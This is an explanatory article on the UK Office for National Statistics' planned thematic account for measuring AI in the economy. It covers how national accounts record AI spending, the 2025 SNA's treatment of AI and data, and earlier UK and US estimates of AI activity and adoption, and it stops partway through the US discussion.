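# The UK's planned AI thematic account: how the Office for National Statistics intends to measure AI in the economy

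## How national accounts record spending on AI

On 21 September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the UK's official economic figures, published *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The plan describes how the ONS will build a set of tables showing what AI contributes to the economy, following the same rules used for gross domestic product (GDP), but it does not yet include an estimate.

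The official figures already include what British businesses spend on AI services, on building AI systems and on the machines that run them, but under software, computer services, wages and hardware. The ONS attributes the difficulty of isolating AI's effect to a lack of "granularity and visibility" in the statistical frameworks. The UK still follows the 2008 edition of the international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which covers software and research but, unlike the 2025 edition, does not explicitly mention AI.

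### Three routes to GDP

National accounts are the integrated set of statistics on a country's production, income, spending and wealth. Statisticians use them to calculate GDP, the value of the goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year, and can do so in three ways. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, lists the components of each method.

The production route starts from gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what a producer makes minus the goods and services it uses up in making it. GDP is the sum of every industry's GVA, plus taxes on products such as VAT, minus subsidies on products. The income route adds up what people and companies earn from the same production: employees' pay, company profits (called "gross operating surplus" in the accounts), the earnings of the self-employed, and taxes less subsidies on production. The expenditure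 route adds up final spending (consumption, investment and exports) and subtracts imports, because the spending figures include things made abroad. A laptop from Taiwan, for example, is added as a purchase and subtracted as an import.

The three totals match in theory but differ in practice because they rest on different surveys and administrative records, each with its own errors. The ONS reconciles them once a year in supply and use tables, which show the industries and imports that supply each product and the buyers who use it. The ONS's guide to the national accounts describes a grid of 112 industry groups and 112 product groups. In this grid, the supply of each product must equal its use, and the value of each industry's output must equal the cost of its inputs plus the pay and profit it generates.

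The United Nations' *Thematic Accounts*, a draft chapter for the 2025 SNA, shows how this connects the three routes in a toy economy of apple growers, cider makers, shops and hauliers. Their combined output is worth 151. They use up 51 of each other's products and of imports to produce it, which leaves GVA of 100. Taxes on products add 32, so GDP is 132. On the spending side, households consume 129, exports add 23 and imports subtract 20, which also gives 132. The income side must agree as well, because the 100 of GVA is what remains for wages, profits and taxes on production.

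Raw data do not balance on their own. The ONS explains that its statisticians first check each source separately, then compare supply with demand for each product and adjust the weaker figures. They then do the same for each industry, which usually upsets the product balances, so they repeat both steps until products and industries balance. An algorithm removes the small differences that remain. The first balance for a given year arrives about 18 months after the year ends; the ONS (2026) planned to publish the first balance for 2024 in Blue Book 2026, the annual edition of the accounts. For more recent periods, it carries the last balanced level forward using movements in the income, expenditure and production totals. Anything built on these tables, including an AI account, will start from figures that are a year or two old.

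### Used up or invested

The way a business's AI spending affects GDP depends on whether national accounts record it as intermediate consumption or gross fixed capital formation (GFCF). Intermediate consumption covers goods and services that a business uses up in production within the period, such as electricity or a monthly software subscription. GFCF is investment in assets that a business uses in production for more than a year, such as buildings, servers and software. Investment counts as final spending, so it enters GDP directly. Statisticians subtract intermediate consumption from the value of output to calculate GVA.

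*Data centres and the UK National Accounts*, an ONS article of August 2026, sets out which spending on computing counts as investment, recorded as gross fixed capital formation (GFCF), and which counts as intermediate consumption. Servers, storage devices and networking equipment are recorded in GFCF as information and communications technology (ICT) equipment, and AI models are recorded there as software. Software that a business licenses for more than a year is also investment, while a licence of a year or less is intermediate consumption. Cloud computing is a service that the customer buys and uses up, so it is intermediate consumption too.

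When a business buys an asset, there is a transaction that the ONS can ask it to report. The ONS's *Business investment in the UK quality and methods guide* (2026) describes a quarterly survey of 24,500 businesses as the main source. Own-account software, which an organisation makes for its own use, is harder to measure because it is never sold and so has no price.

Statisticians usually value software that a firm writes for its own use at what it cost to make. Josh Martin, in a post for the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a research centre, explains how the ONS does this. It identifies workers in relevant occupations from an annual survey of earnings, assumes that they spend some fraction of their time writing software for their employer, and treats that fraction of their wages as investment. It then adds pensions and other labour costs, the goods and services they used, a share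 of overheads, the cost of using capital assets, and an assumed profit margin to approximate a market price. The software counts both as the firm's output and as an asset it acquires, so a higher estimate raises all three measures of GDP by the same amount.

This method models in-house software investment rather than counting it directly, and it can be slow to pick up changes because the earnings survey covers only one point in the year, in early April. In *Methodological Developments for the Estimation of Own-account Software Investment in the UK* (2022), Martin redid the estimates with the quarterly Labour Force Survey. The two series were close from 2002 to 2019 and then diverged. The ONS's figures were roughly flat in 2020 and fell by about 15% in 2021, while Martin's rose quickly and then levelled off. Part of the gap may come from a processing error in the ONS series, which has since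 been corrected, and the ONS introduced newer earnings data and updated occupation codes in its 2025 accounts. Still, an annual survey is poorly suited to measuring activity that changes within the year, as companies' work on AI systems probably does.

### Codes for industries and codes for products

Two lists of codes organise the national accounts. One is the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), which lists industries. Each business unit that reports to the ONS gets one SIC code based on its dominant activity, so a bank that employs a thousand machine-learning engineers is still classified as a bank. The government had this problem when it tried to track the sectors favoured by its industrial strategy. It acknowledges in its *Industrial Strategy economic indicators methodology note, October to December 2025* that the SIC does not always capture subsectors such as artificial intelligence.

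The Classification of Products by Activity (CPA) is the list of products used to label the rows of the supply and use tables. Its codes depend on what is sold, not who sells it, but the CPA developed alongside the industry list. *Supply and Use Tables*, a chapter of the European accounting rules of 1995, describes the two as fully aligned, with each product group showing the principal products of the matching industry. The categories are also broad. Code 26.2 covers computers and peripherals, so a server used to train a language model has the same code as one used to run a payroll.

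### Thematic, extended and satellite accounts

Statisticians faced this difficulty long before AI, most famously with tourism, which does not correspond to any industry in the standard list. Tourists buy from hotels, airlines, restaurants and museums, which also serve local people. Compilers of a tourism account therefore separate what visitors spent on each product from what everyone else spent, and add up the visitors' part. A restaurant meal counts towards the tourism total only if a visitor bought it. Counting it there does not change the measured size of the restaurant industry or GDP.

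A thematic account is a set of tables that split and rearrange national accounts figures to show one activity, while keeping the core accounting rules. The United Nations chapter describes how to compile one. Compilers first define the activity precisely, because otherwise they will argue over every borderline industry. Next they find the industry columns and product rows that fall partly inside the boundary and split them, often with outside data such as administrative records or electronic transactions. Then they regroup the pieces and, where they can, add figures on investment, jobs or physical quantities. Most of the uncertainty comes from the splitting, and balancing the totals afterwards does not make a guessed share more reliable.

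An extended account goes beyond the core rules, usually by putting a money value on something that nobody paid for. In a 2024 paper for NSCASE, the committee that advises the UK's National Statistician on standards for economic statistics, the ONS gave unpaid household work and free digital services as typical subjects. Suppose households in the apple economy drive themselves, and a compiler values that driving at 30. Fuel and maintenance of 5 would then count as inputs to it, so GVA would rise by 25, from 100 to 125. A thematic account of transport would leave GVA at 100 and show how much of it came from moving people and goods. A thematic account may include supplementary figures on something outside the core rules, but its focus stays within them.

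The ONS has chosen a thematic account for AI, which includes what a company pays for a chatbot. The benefit that someone gets from a free chatbot, beyond anything that was paid for, belongs in an extended account.

"Satellite account" is the older name for both, and it lingers. The ONS's own website files the AI plan under "Satellite accounts".

### One insurer and £4 million

Take an invented case. In one year a UK insurer pays £1 million to a foreign company for an AI subscription, spends £2 million on staff who build an AI system of its own, and buys £1 million of imported servers. What happens to GDP that year depends on some assumptions:

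- The subscription lasts twelve months and falls entirely within the year.
- The insurer sells the same amount of insurance as it would have done anyway, and cuts no other cost.
- The developers are new hires who would not otherwise have been working in the UK.
- The ONS values their system at exactly their pay, £2 million, and the insurer will use it for more than a year.
- The servers come straight from abroad, and the insurer bears the risks and takes the benefits of owning them.
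- There are no taxes or dealers' margins, and all sums are in the prices of the year.

| Spending | Where it appears | Production | Income | Expenditure | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI subscription, £1m | Intermediate consumption; imports of services | Inputs +£1m, so GVA −£1m | Profit −£1m | Imports +£1m | −£1m |
| Staff building an AI system, £2m | Employees' pay; own-account software in GFCF | Output +£2m, so GVA +£2m | Pay +£2m, profit unchanged | Investment +£2m | +£2m |
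| Imported servers, £1m | ICT equipment in GFCF; imports of goods | No change | No change | Investment +£1m, imports +£1m | £0 |
| Total, £4m | | +£1m | +£1m | +£1m | +£1m |

On these assumptions, the purchase of AI in the first row reduces GDP. The insurer used up £1 million of imports and had nothing more to sell, so its value added fell. If the tool brings in an extra £1 million of sales to UK households in the same year, and those households spend no less on anything else, GDP does not fall. A productive tool should eventually pay for itself, but the gain would appear in the accounts as more or cheaper insurance, not as AI.

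The type of contract can also change the effect on GDP, even when the technology is the same. If the insurer had paid the same £1 million for a three-year software licence, the accounts would treat it as investment. The investment and the import would cancel out, as they do for the servers, and the whole £4 million would raise GDP by £2 million instead of £1 million.

The national accounts treat the £2 million spent on staff as though the insurer had sold software to itself. Its wage bill and output both rise, so its profit does not change. The recorded figure would be higher than £2 million once the ONS had added overheads and a margin. However, the ONS does not see individual projects, only occupations and pay in a survey. If the staff who built the software have job titles outside the relevant occupations, the model records no new asset, the extra wages reduce profit, and GDP does not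 change.

The ONS says that importing data centre equipment, such as servers, can reduce the short-term effect of investment on measured growth, though the equipment still adds to the country's stock of capital. Buying an asset does not affect income in the year of purchase, because a business does not deduct the price from that year's gross profit. GDP is also a "gross" measure, so nothing is deducted as the asset wears out.

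The published tables include all of the £4 million, but no line in them is labelled AI. The subscription is counted in the insurance industry's purchases of computer services and also in the country's imports of services. The developers' pay is in the insurance industry's wage bill, and their system is in software investment. The servers are in ICT equipment and in imports of computers, along with machines that other firms bought to host websites or store invoices. The insurer's industry code remains insurance.

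## How the international accounting standard came to name AI, 2008 to 2025

The insurer's AI spending has no line of its own because UK statisticians take their list of assets from the 2008 SNA, which counts AI as software. Software belongs to a group of assets called "intellectual property products", which also includes databases and research and development. A company that wrote a machine-learning program in 2010 was therefore already adding to recorded investment in software.

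Naming AI in the 2025 SNA was therefore mostly relabelling, and does not by itself affect GDP. The new edition does increase GDP by treating data as something that businesses produce and invest in. Part of the debate about AI was over how to classify the data that developers use to train it.

### Software, research or something new

The people revising the SNA worked through guidance notes, each proposing one change. The Advisory Expert Group reviewed the notes, and national statistics offices commented on them. The first draft of the note on AI, DZ.7, was the Digitalisation Task Team's *Recording Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* (2021). The team was mainly concerned with jobs. It wrote that machines had so far replaced mostly rule-based and physical work, but that AI could replace work that needs reasoning and judgement. Anyone tracking that change would need figures for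 AI separate from those for other capital.

The team first raised the possibility that AI is a separate factor of production, alongside labour and capital. Like a machine, an AI system has to be produced, but it then makes decisions as a worker does. It was simpler to treat AI as a produced asset under the existing SNA rules, which already covered anything that firms make with labour and equipment and then use repeatedly to make other things.

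The team limited the AI asset to the program and excluded the hardware. If AI included the hardware, the team reasoned, accountants would be saying that the main purpose of a driverless car is to think, when its purpose is to move people and goods. A driverless tractor bought by a farmer therefore counts as a tractor.

The team also considered classifying AI as research and development, which the SNA defines as creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge and finds new uses for it. The team thought that neither this definition nor the one for software fully covered AI, since an AI system carries out tasks as well as embodying knowledge. It chose software because AI is essentially a set of programs, and because firms obtain AI as they do software, by writing it, buying it, adapting someone else's or getting it inside a machine. To make AI fit better, the team proposed widening the definition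 of intellectual property products to include "intelligent systems".

This was a practical choice, but it means that even a perfect measure of a country's AI software would leave out the servers that run it and the AI built into tractors and robots.

### What 48 respondents thought

In its *Conclusions* (2021), the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts asked for a firmer definition and more work on training data before the note went out for comment. The group's *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (2022) covers the results of that consultation, which drew 48 replies from 46 economies.

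| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Add intelligent systems to the definition of intellectual property products | 44 | 4 |
| Adopt the proposed definition of AI | 40 | 8 |
| Show AI as a separate item within software | 38 | 10 |
| Leave training data out of the value of self-made AI | 38 | 10 |
| Leave the data services an AI needs to operate out of its value | 42 | 5 |
| Create product codes for AI | 42 | 6 |
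| Create no new industry codes for AI | 40 | 7 |

The proposed definition described AI as a program running a system capable of "recognition and reasoning consistent with human recognition and reasoning". Germany thought this would take in systems that are clearly not AI. Finland thought "consistent with" claimed too much for the machines. France wanted a description of typical cases instead, because it would be hard to tell which systems count as AI, or have stopped counting. (Israel voted against only so that it could leave a comment.)

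In July 2022 the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, in its *Conclusions* (2022), accepted a longer wording. The version in the endorsed note, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, refers to "recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction emulating human recognition, reasoning, and communication". The experts had also asked the drafters to explain how to treat outdated AI systems and how to tell AI from other software in practice. The note suggests that businesses could identify AI by features such as machine learning and the ability to work without human input. It has no rule for outdated systems, so a statistician has to decide whether a spam filter from 2005, which arguably meets the definition, still belongs in the AI figure.

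The separate item for AI, an "of which" item showing how much of the software total is AI, met the most serious opposition. Six of the ten EU respondents were among those opposed. Canada said businesses would find it extremely difficult to split AI from their other software and research, and that the split would be impossible to estimate for assets they make themselves. Brazil could not tell which workers and companies produce AI and which produce ordinary software or databases. Romania expected some businesses to report the same spending twice.

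These objections are strong because they come from the offices that would have to produce the figures. They also apply to the UK, because the ONS estimates in-house software from occupations and pay, and a programmer's job title does not show whether the program was a language model or a payroll system. The proposal survived mainly because it was voluntary. Germany opposed splitting up the software class but had no objection to optional "of which" lines.

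Nobody had to show that a separate AI line would work before it was added to the standard. Andrew Baer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented the endorsed note that September. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of AI in the national accounts* (Baer, 2022) listed no testing requirement and suggested only that countries wanting a separate AI figure might try out their survey questions first. Ten of the 48 respondents had offered to help with experimental estimates, but none of the ten were from the EU.

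The UK sent two replies. In one, it complained that analysts of the AI sector could not use official statistics because the industry codes leave AI out. It also argued that identifying the sector from national accounts would "remain impossible" without separate codes. Most countries disagreed. The drafters reasoned that AI is a new way of providing existing services, and that in-house teams and ordinary software firms do much of the development. That is a fair description of how businesses make AI, but the UK did not get the code it wanted.

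### How data became an asset

The 2021 draft included the cost of training data in the value of an AI system, because a developer has to assemble the data to build the system and would try to recover the cost in the price if it sold the system. The endorsed note excludes that cost because another part of the revision was about to make data a separate asset. Counting the same data as both data and AI would have inflated the investment figures.

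The 2008 SNA counted databases as assets but not the information in them. When a firm built a database for its own use, the accounts included the cost of organising the files but not the cost of gathering the information, whereas the price of a database built for sale reflected its contents too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, says in its *Research Spotlight* that the new treatment resolves this inconsistency.

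The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a late draft of the new SNA's chapter on digitalisation, defines data as information that is produced by observing things and recording them in digital form, and that brings an economic benefit in production. An insurer that records how its customers drive and uses the records to set premiums is producing a data asset. Computer logs that nobody uses do not count. Data counts as investment only if it also stays useful for more than a year. Much data does not last that long, including the browsing records behind targeted advertising, and firms often cannot separate the cost of short-lived data from the rest. The chapter therefore lets statisticians treat all of it as an asset with a short average life. This is workable, but it counts some running costs as investment and so raises measured value added.

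Data went through testing, unlike the AI line. The Advisory Expert Group asked for a test, due by early 2023, of whether statistics offices could estimate the cost of producing data, separate it from spending on software, and leave out data with no clear economic benefit. The Eurostat-IMF task team, drawn from national offices and international organisations, then wrote a handbook on measuring data in the national accounts. The team met seven times from August 2023 to agree on common concepts, and planned to release the handbook when the new SNA was officially endorsed.

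Early American figures suggest the effect on growth is small. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA article with experimental estimates, estimates that counting the data businesses produce for themselves would have raised average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

### Market price and cost

When a business buys an asset, the national accounts value it at the price paid. For software that a business makes in-house, the SNA calls for an estimate of the price it would have sold for, and falls back on production cost only when nobody can make that estimate. In practice, cost is the usual basis. A price reflects what the buyer expected the asset to be worth, which production cost does not capture.

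The difference affects how much is recorded as AI. Suppose a firm spends £2 million building a model and £1 million assembling the data to train it. If the firm keeps the model, it records £2 million of AI and £1 million of data under the endorsed note. If it sells the model for £3 million to cover both costs, the buyer records £3 million of AI, 50% more for the same model. DZ.7 acknowledges that this could happen and accepts it in order to avoid double counting.

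Under the late draft of chapter 22, however, statisticians "may" include data in the cost of an AI program if the firm assembled the data solely to build that program and cannot use it again. The full £3 million would then be recorded under AI for the firm that keeps its model. Because this treatment is optional, two countries with identical AI firms could publish different figures for AI while both following the standard.

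More broadly, the UK told the consultation that cost is a weak proxy for the value of AI, because a system that learns by itself can become worth far more than its maker spent on it. Cost is to some extent a weak proxy for the value of other software too. Two programs that cost the same to write enter the accounts at the same value, even if one transforms a business and staff abandon the other after a month. But the gap between cost and value could be wider for AI, and none of the drafts contains a better method for systems that never go on sale.

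Learning also complicates depreciation. Statisticians write down the value of machines and software over time because machines wear out and programs become obsolete. The Advisory Expert Group noted in 2021 that AI software might instead gain value with use, and Germany asked for guidance on depreciation. According to the United Nations draft, statisticians should record no new investment when an AI program learns while in use, since the cost is probably small, but they may lower its depreciation rate or assume a long life. That suits a program that keeps improving, but a model that its developer replaces every few months would need a higher rate or a shorter life.

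### AI that a business rents

None of this covers AI that a business uses as a service. The new SNA still treats most cloud computing as intermediate consumption, but the late draft makes two exceptions. A customer who has a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk becomes the server's economic owner, so the server counts as the customer's investment. Software licences of more than a year also count as investment, as before, and the draft extends this to one-year licences that renew automatically. Under the 2025 SNA, the insurer's £1 million would still be intermediate consumption if it bought pay-per-use access to a foreign company's model, but it would become investment if it bought a one-year licence for AI software that renews automatically.

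When the draft chapter went out for comment in 2024, a respondent pointed out that its section on AI did not mention AI services. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the editors responded by adding a few words to the section on cloud computing. In another comment, a respondent asked how a line for AI assets would help anyone analyse the labour market, the purpose given in the draft, and the editors promised to make the wording clearer.

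The project began with the worry that AI would replace workers, but a call centre that replaces half its staff with a rented AI service adds nothing to the AI asset line. Its spending on the service counts as a purchase of computer services, as it would have under the 2008 edition.

### What the thematic and digital tables add

A thematic account can cover bought, built and rented AI together, because it can regroup products and industries. The 2025 SNA has a chapter on thematic accounts, which replaces the 2008 chapter on satellite accounts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Chapter 23 Thematic accounts* already uses the new terms.

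The chapter sets requirements for countries that choose to build an account. Compilers who go beyond the core rules in an extended account must still keep production consistent with income and supply equal to use, and must label their figures so that nobody mistakes them for the standard ones. When asked during consultation, the United Nations editors agreed that compilers may use experimental methods in both thematic and extended accounts. An earlier draft of the chapter lists common subjects for thematic accounts, such as transport, culture and the digital economy, but does not include AI.

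Digital supply and use tables are the closest thing to an existing template. They extend the ordinary tables by showing which goods and services customers order online, which ones suppliers deliver online, and which producers depend on digital platforms. The late draft of chapter 22 suggests they could also show cloud computing separately, which would at least narrow down where AI services are. Eurostat (2022) described them as supplementary tables that do not change the core accounts.

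Filling them in is harder. According to Eurostat's slides, Dutch statisticians lacked the data to separate cloud computing from other digital services such as software. They also lacked data on imports of platforms' services, and the questions in the survey they used for information on technology changed every year. Statistical offices will struggle to measure the AI part of cloud computing if they have no separate data on cloud computing itself.

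### What countries have to do

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 SNA on 5 March 2025. In an announcement reposted by EACCNY, a business chamber in New York, the IMF encourages countries to implement it by 2029–2030. On 10 June, the UN Economic and Social Council passed a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote. The resolution recommends the standard to countries but does not compel them to use it.

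A country that follows the 2025 SNA has to count long-lived data as a produced asset and AI systems as software, because those rules determine what investment and GDP include. The standard only encourages countries to publish a separate figure for AI. The digital tables are optional. The Advisory Expert Group proposed in 2021 that countries could start with a few priority indicators and work up to the full set. The chapter on thematic accounts encourages some subjects, including labour and the digital economy, and leaves the rest to national offices. Once the UK adopts the new standard, the ONS could therefore follow it in full without publishing anything on AI.

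Countries can also depart from the standard deliberately. In April 2024 the ONS took the draft chapters on digitalisation and thematic accounts to NSCASE and asked whether the UK should depart from the standard on either topic. The deadline for sending comments to the UN had already passed, so the advice could affect only what the UK did. The ONS thought the thematic accounts chapter contained "nothing particularly controversial", but it wanted a familiar worked example, such as tourism, and suggested merging the chapter into others. One test for departing from the manuals, in a later NSCASE paper (2025), is whether doing so lets users compare the UK with economies that have a similar mix of industries.

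In a minor comment on the draft, the ONS wrote that new business models in fast-changing parts of the economy often cut across the old categories of industry and product. It said that regrouping existing figures would let statisticians respond without redesigning their surveys. The same argument could now be made for its AI account.

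## Earlier estimates of AI activity and use, 2023 to 2026

Statisticians can regroup existing figures only if they know roughly how much of each figure is AI. Before the ONS published its plan, other researchers had tried to find this out in three ways. Some listed the companies that sell AI and estimated their earnings. Others asked businesses whether they used it. A third group used the national accounts to work out how much AI-related spending had added to growth. The results are hard to compare and can't be added together because they are a sum of money, a percentage of businesses and a share of GDP growth.

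### A list of AI companies

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) puts the AI revenue of UK companies at £23.9 billion in 2024 and their AI-related GVA at £11.8 billion. A group led by the consultancy Perspective Economics produced the estimates for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

No industry code identifies AI companies, so the consultants made their own list. They agreed on a taxonomy of AI products and services, then used language models to search websites, news, social media and official sources for companies that fitted it. They looked those companies up in Companies House records and commercial databases. The list covers companies that sell AI products, services or infrastructure but excludes those that only use AI made by others, so the insurer in the earlier example would be missing however much it spent. The consultants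 admit that this distinction has become harder to make because many companies now build products on someone else's model.

The 2024 list has 5,862 companies. The consultants call 3,292 of them "dedicated", meaning that their main revenue comes from their own AI technology. The other 2,570 are "diversified" companies, which sell AI as part of a broader business. (One table in the study gives 2,750, but the breakdown by size adds up to 2,570.) Few companies on the list build large models. About 1% are tagged for frontier models and 2% for training foundation models, while 37% are tagged for advising on how to deploy AI. A company can have several tags.

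For a dedicated company, the consultants count all revenue, staff and GVA as AI. For a diversified company, they use web data to estimate the share of employees who work on AI, then count the same share of the company's revenue and GVA as AI. A software company with £100 million of revenue and 500 staff, 50 of whom work on AI, would add £10 million to the AI revenue total.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
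|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| AI employment | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
| AI revenue, dedicated companies | £5.2bn | £4.5bn | £4.9bn |
| AI revenue, diversified companies | £5.4bn | £9.7bn | £19.0bn |
| AI revenue, total | £10.6bn | £14.2bn | £23.9bn |
| AI GVA, total | £3.7bn | £5.8bn | £11.8bn |

Diversified companies account for £19.0 billion of the revenue and about £9.6 billion of the GVA, so most of the total depends on how they are counted. Splitting their revenue by headcount assumes that someone working on AI brings in as much as the average colleague. But an AI team may spend years on a product that earns almost nothing, or a few engineers may have built the product that every customer pays for.

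The published totals imply about £173,000 of GVA per AI worker in diversified companies and £72,000 in dedicated ones. If AI workers in diversified companies produced only as much as those in dedicated companies, total GVA would be about £6.2 billion instead of £11.8 billion. An untested assumption about output per worker could therefore change the estimate by almost half. The higher figure may still be the better one, since large companies may get more out of each worker.

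The growth figures are less reliable than the levels. Between 2023 and 2024, estimated GVA rose by 103% and AI employment by 33%, so GVA per AI worker rose from about £90,000 to £137,000. AI workers are unlikely to have become that much more productive. The list of companies also changed a lot, with the number of large companies doubling from 159 to 320. Large companies now bring in 85% of the revenue. The UK government study attributes the new large companies partly to new AI services and partly to how companies describe what they sell. It gives Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group as examples.

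In the study, the 2,116 companies that stayed on the list from 2022 to 2024 increased their AI revenue by £6.2 billion, from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion, while total AI revenue rose by £13.3 billion. By this rough check, more than half of the recorded growth came from companies joining the list, net of those leaving it. Some of the newcomers were start-ups, but others had existed for decades.

According to the study, the increase in revenue "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling", for example from data analytics to AI. The consultants tightened their entry criteria for 2024 because so many companies had begun to mention AI in their marketing. The stricter criteria should exclude a company that has only changed its website, but they are less effective when an established software company that sells some AI starts describing more of its staff as AI staff.

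The GVA figures also involve modelling. According to the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*, written for the first edition, the consultants multiplied staff numbers by estimates of GVA per full-time worker. In the first edition of the *Artificial intelligence sector study* itself, large companies generated 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue and smaller ones much less. By 2024, the figure among dedicated companies was about 52p for large ones, 27p for medium-sized ones and 83p for those with fewer than ten staff. The smallest companies' ratio may be high because the model assigns a start-up the value its staff would normally produce, even when it has hardly any sales. The sums are too small to affect the total much, but they could distort comparisons between start-ups and large companies.

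These figures may already be out of date. The *Artificial Intelligence sector study* page from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade covers the whole annual series and describes estimates that run from 2022 to 2025.

### Asking businesses whether they use AI

The company list leaves out businesses that buy AI or build it for themselves. Surveys are the usual way to find them. In its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, the ONS lists several technologies and asks businesses which ones they use. The ONS's *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), released on 20 July, covers the results from September 2023 to June 2026.

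Over that period the share of businesses with 10 or more employees that reported using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% to about 35%. In June 2026 it was 28% among businesses with fewer than 10 employees and 49% among those with 250 or more. The share was 58% among information and communication businesses and 13% among construction businesses. Large language models were the most common technology, at 18%, followed by tools that create images or video (16%) and machine learning for processing data (12%).

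Every 100 businesses used about 17 AI technologies between them in 2023 and about 56 in 2026, and more than four-fifths of the increase came from businesses that had not used AI before. The average adopter used 1.4 technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. The ONS calls this relatively shallow adoption and infers that AI has so far transformed few of the businesses that use it.

The count doesn't quite support that inference. New users probably start with one tool, which lowers the average even if existing users are adding more. A business that uses a single language model to write code, answer customers and check invoices also counts as having one technology. The ONS accepts that the number of technologies is an imperfect guide, and in June 2026 it added questions about how much businesses use AI. Among businesses using AI with 10 or more employees, 10% said they used it extensively, and 15%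 said more than half of their staff used it in their daily work. These answers support the ONS's interpretation better than the count does, though they come from a single survey round and many large businesses were unsure how to answer.

The government runs a separate survey, whose first wave, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, dates from 2025. For the second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026 and later spoke to 50 of them in depth. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% between the two waves. Another 6% planned to adopt it, 24% had no plans to, and 38% thought AI was not relevant to them, down from 51% a year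 earlier.

The two official surveys roughly agree, but other surveys from the same year do not.

| Who was asked | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with 10 or more employees (ONS) | June 2026 | 35% |
| Businesses with fewer than 10 employees (ONS) | June 2026 | 28% |
| Businesses (government telephone survey) | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| Senior executives of UK firms (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 71% |
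| Workers in Great Britain, for work or education (ONS) | May to June 2026 | 55% |

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The ONS thinks the gap between this and other estimates is partly due to how the question was asked. A senior executive asked whether the firm uses any AI may say yes because one department does, while questions about particular workers or functions capture less use. The mix of large and small firms also affects the results. Some workers use chatbots on their own initiative without their employer counting it, and some had education in mind when they answered.

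All the business figures count each business once, whatever its size, a problem that better questions would not solve. According to the population figures in the sector study, 81% of UK businesses with any employees have fewer than ten, and only about 8,000 have 250 or more. A bank that spends £100 million on AI counts as one user, as does a café owner who writes menus with a chatbot. The café may well pay nothing, as the ONS found that businesses in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most often use free software. The ONS also notes that AI without a market price raises questions about how to record it in GDP. Adoption and recorded spending on AI could therefore grow at very different rates.

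Ingham reports that, in the government survey, 65% of businesses using or planning to use AI expected their AI budgets to grow. This figure doesn't measure the size of the increases, so a business expecting a rise from £200 to £300 counts the same as one expecting a rise from £2 million to £3 million.

### What businesses say AI has done for them

Half of the adopters in the government survey said AI had modestly increased their productivity. On operating costs, 24% reported a reduction, 64% no immediate effect and 9% an increase. Administration was the most common use. Only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

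Much of the difference between this finding and that of Yotzov and colleagues comes from who was counted. Nine in ten of the executives they surveyed reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Half of the 32% of businesses that use AI is 16% of all businesses, which is not far from the one in ten executives who did report an effect. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

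In the ONS survey, 63% of the businesses that used AI to improve their operations reported that AI had not changed their headcount, 6% that it had reduced headcount and 1% that it had increased it. The rest were presumably unsure or thought the question did not apply.

These answers would be hard to convert into GDP even if every manager were right. Suppose the insurer uses AI to do the same work with £1 million less in wages. Its managers would report lower costs and higher productivity, but its GVA would not change, because GVA includes both wages and profit, and the £1 million would move from one to the other. GDP would rise only if the insurer sold more, or if the people it no longer employed produced something elsewhere. If the insurer instead saved £1 million on an outside supplier, its own GVA would rise by £1 million, but the supplier would lose the same amount in sales.

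The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. The same executives had seen almost no effect in the previous three years, so their forecasts reflect plans and hopes more than measured effects.

### Starting from the US national accounts

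The third approach is to take the lines of the national accounts where AI spending is recorded and calculate how much they added to growth. It needs no list of companies or new survey. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) did this for the first three quarters of 2025. At the time, many commentators credited AI with most of America's growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman had said that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of the year.

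The three authors, who work at the Bank of Italy, first added up investment in computers, other information processing equipment and software. This total grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the three quarters. (An annualised rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace.) Investment in computers alone, which includes the servers in data centres, grew by 104%, 62% and 46%.

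The contribution of any type of spending to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Technology investment is about 4% of US GDP, so growth of 36% adds about 1.4 percentage points:

0.04 × 36% ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The next step was to subtract imports, which, like the insurer's imported servers, add nothing to GDP. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but they are made in Asia, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. US imports of computers and peripherals grew by 236%, 47% and 24% in the three quarters. The value of server imports almost doubled from the same nine months of 2024, and most of the servers came from Mexico and Vietnam. Subtracting technology imports cut the first-quarter contribution from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

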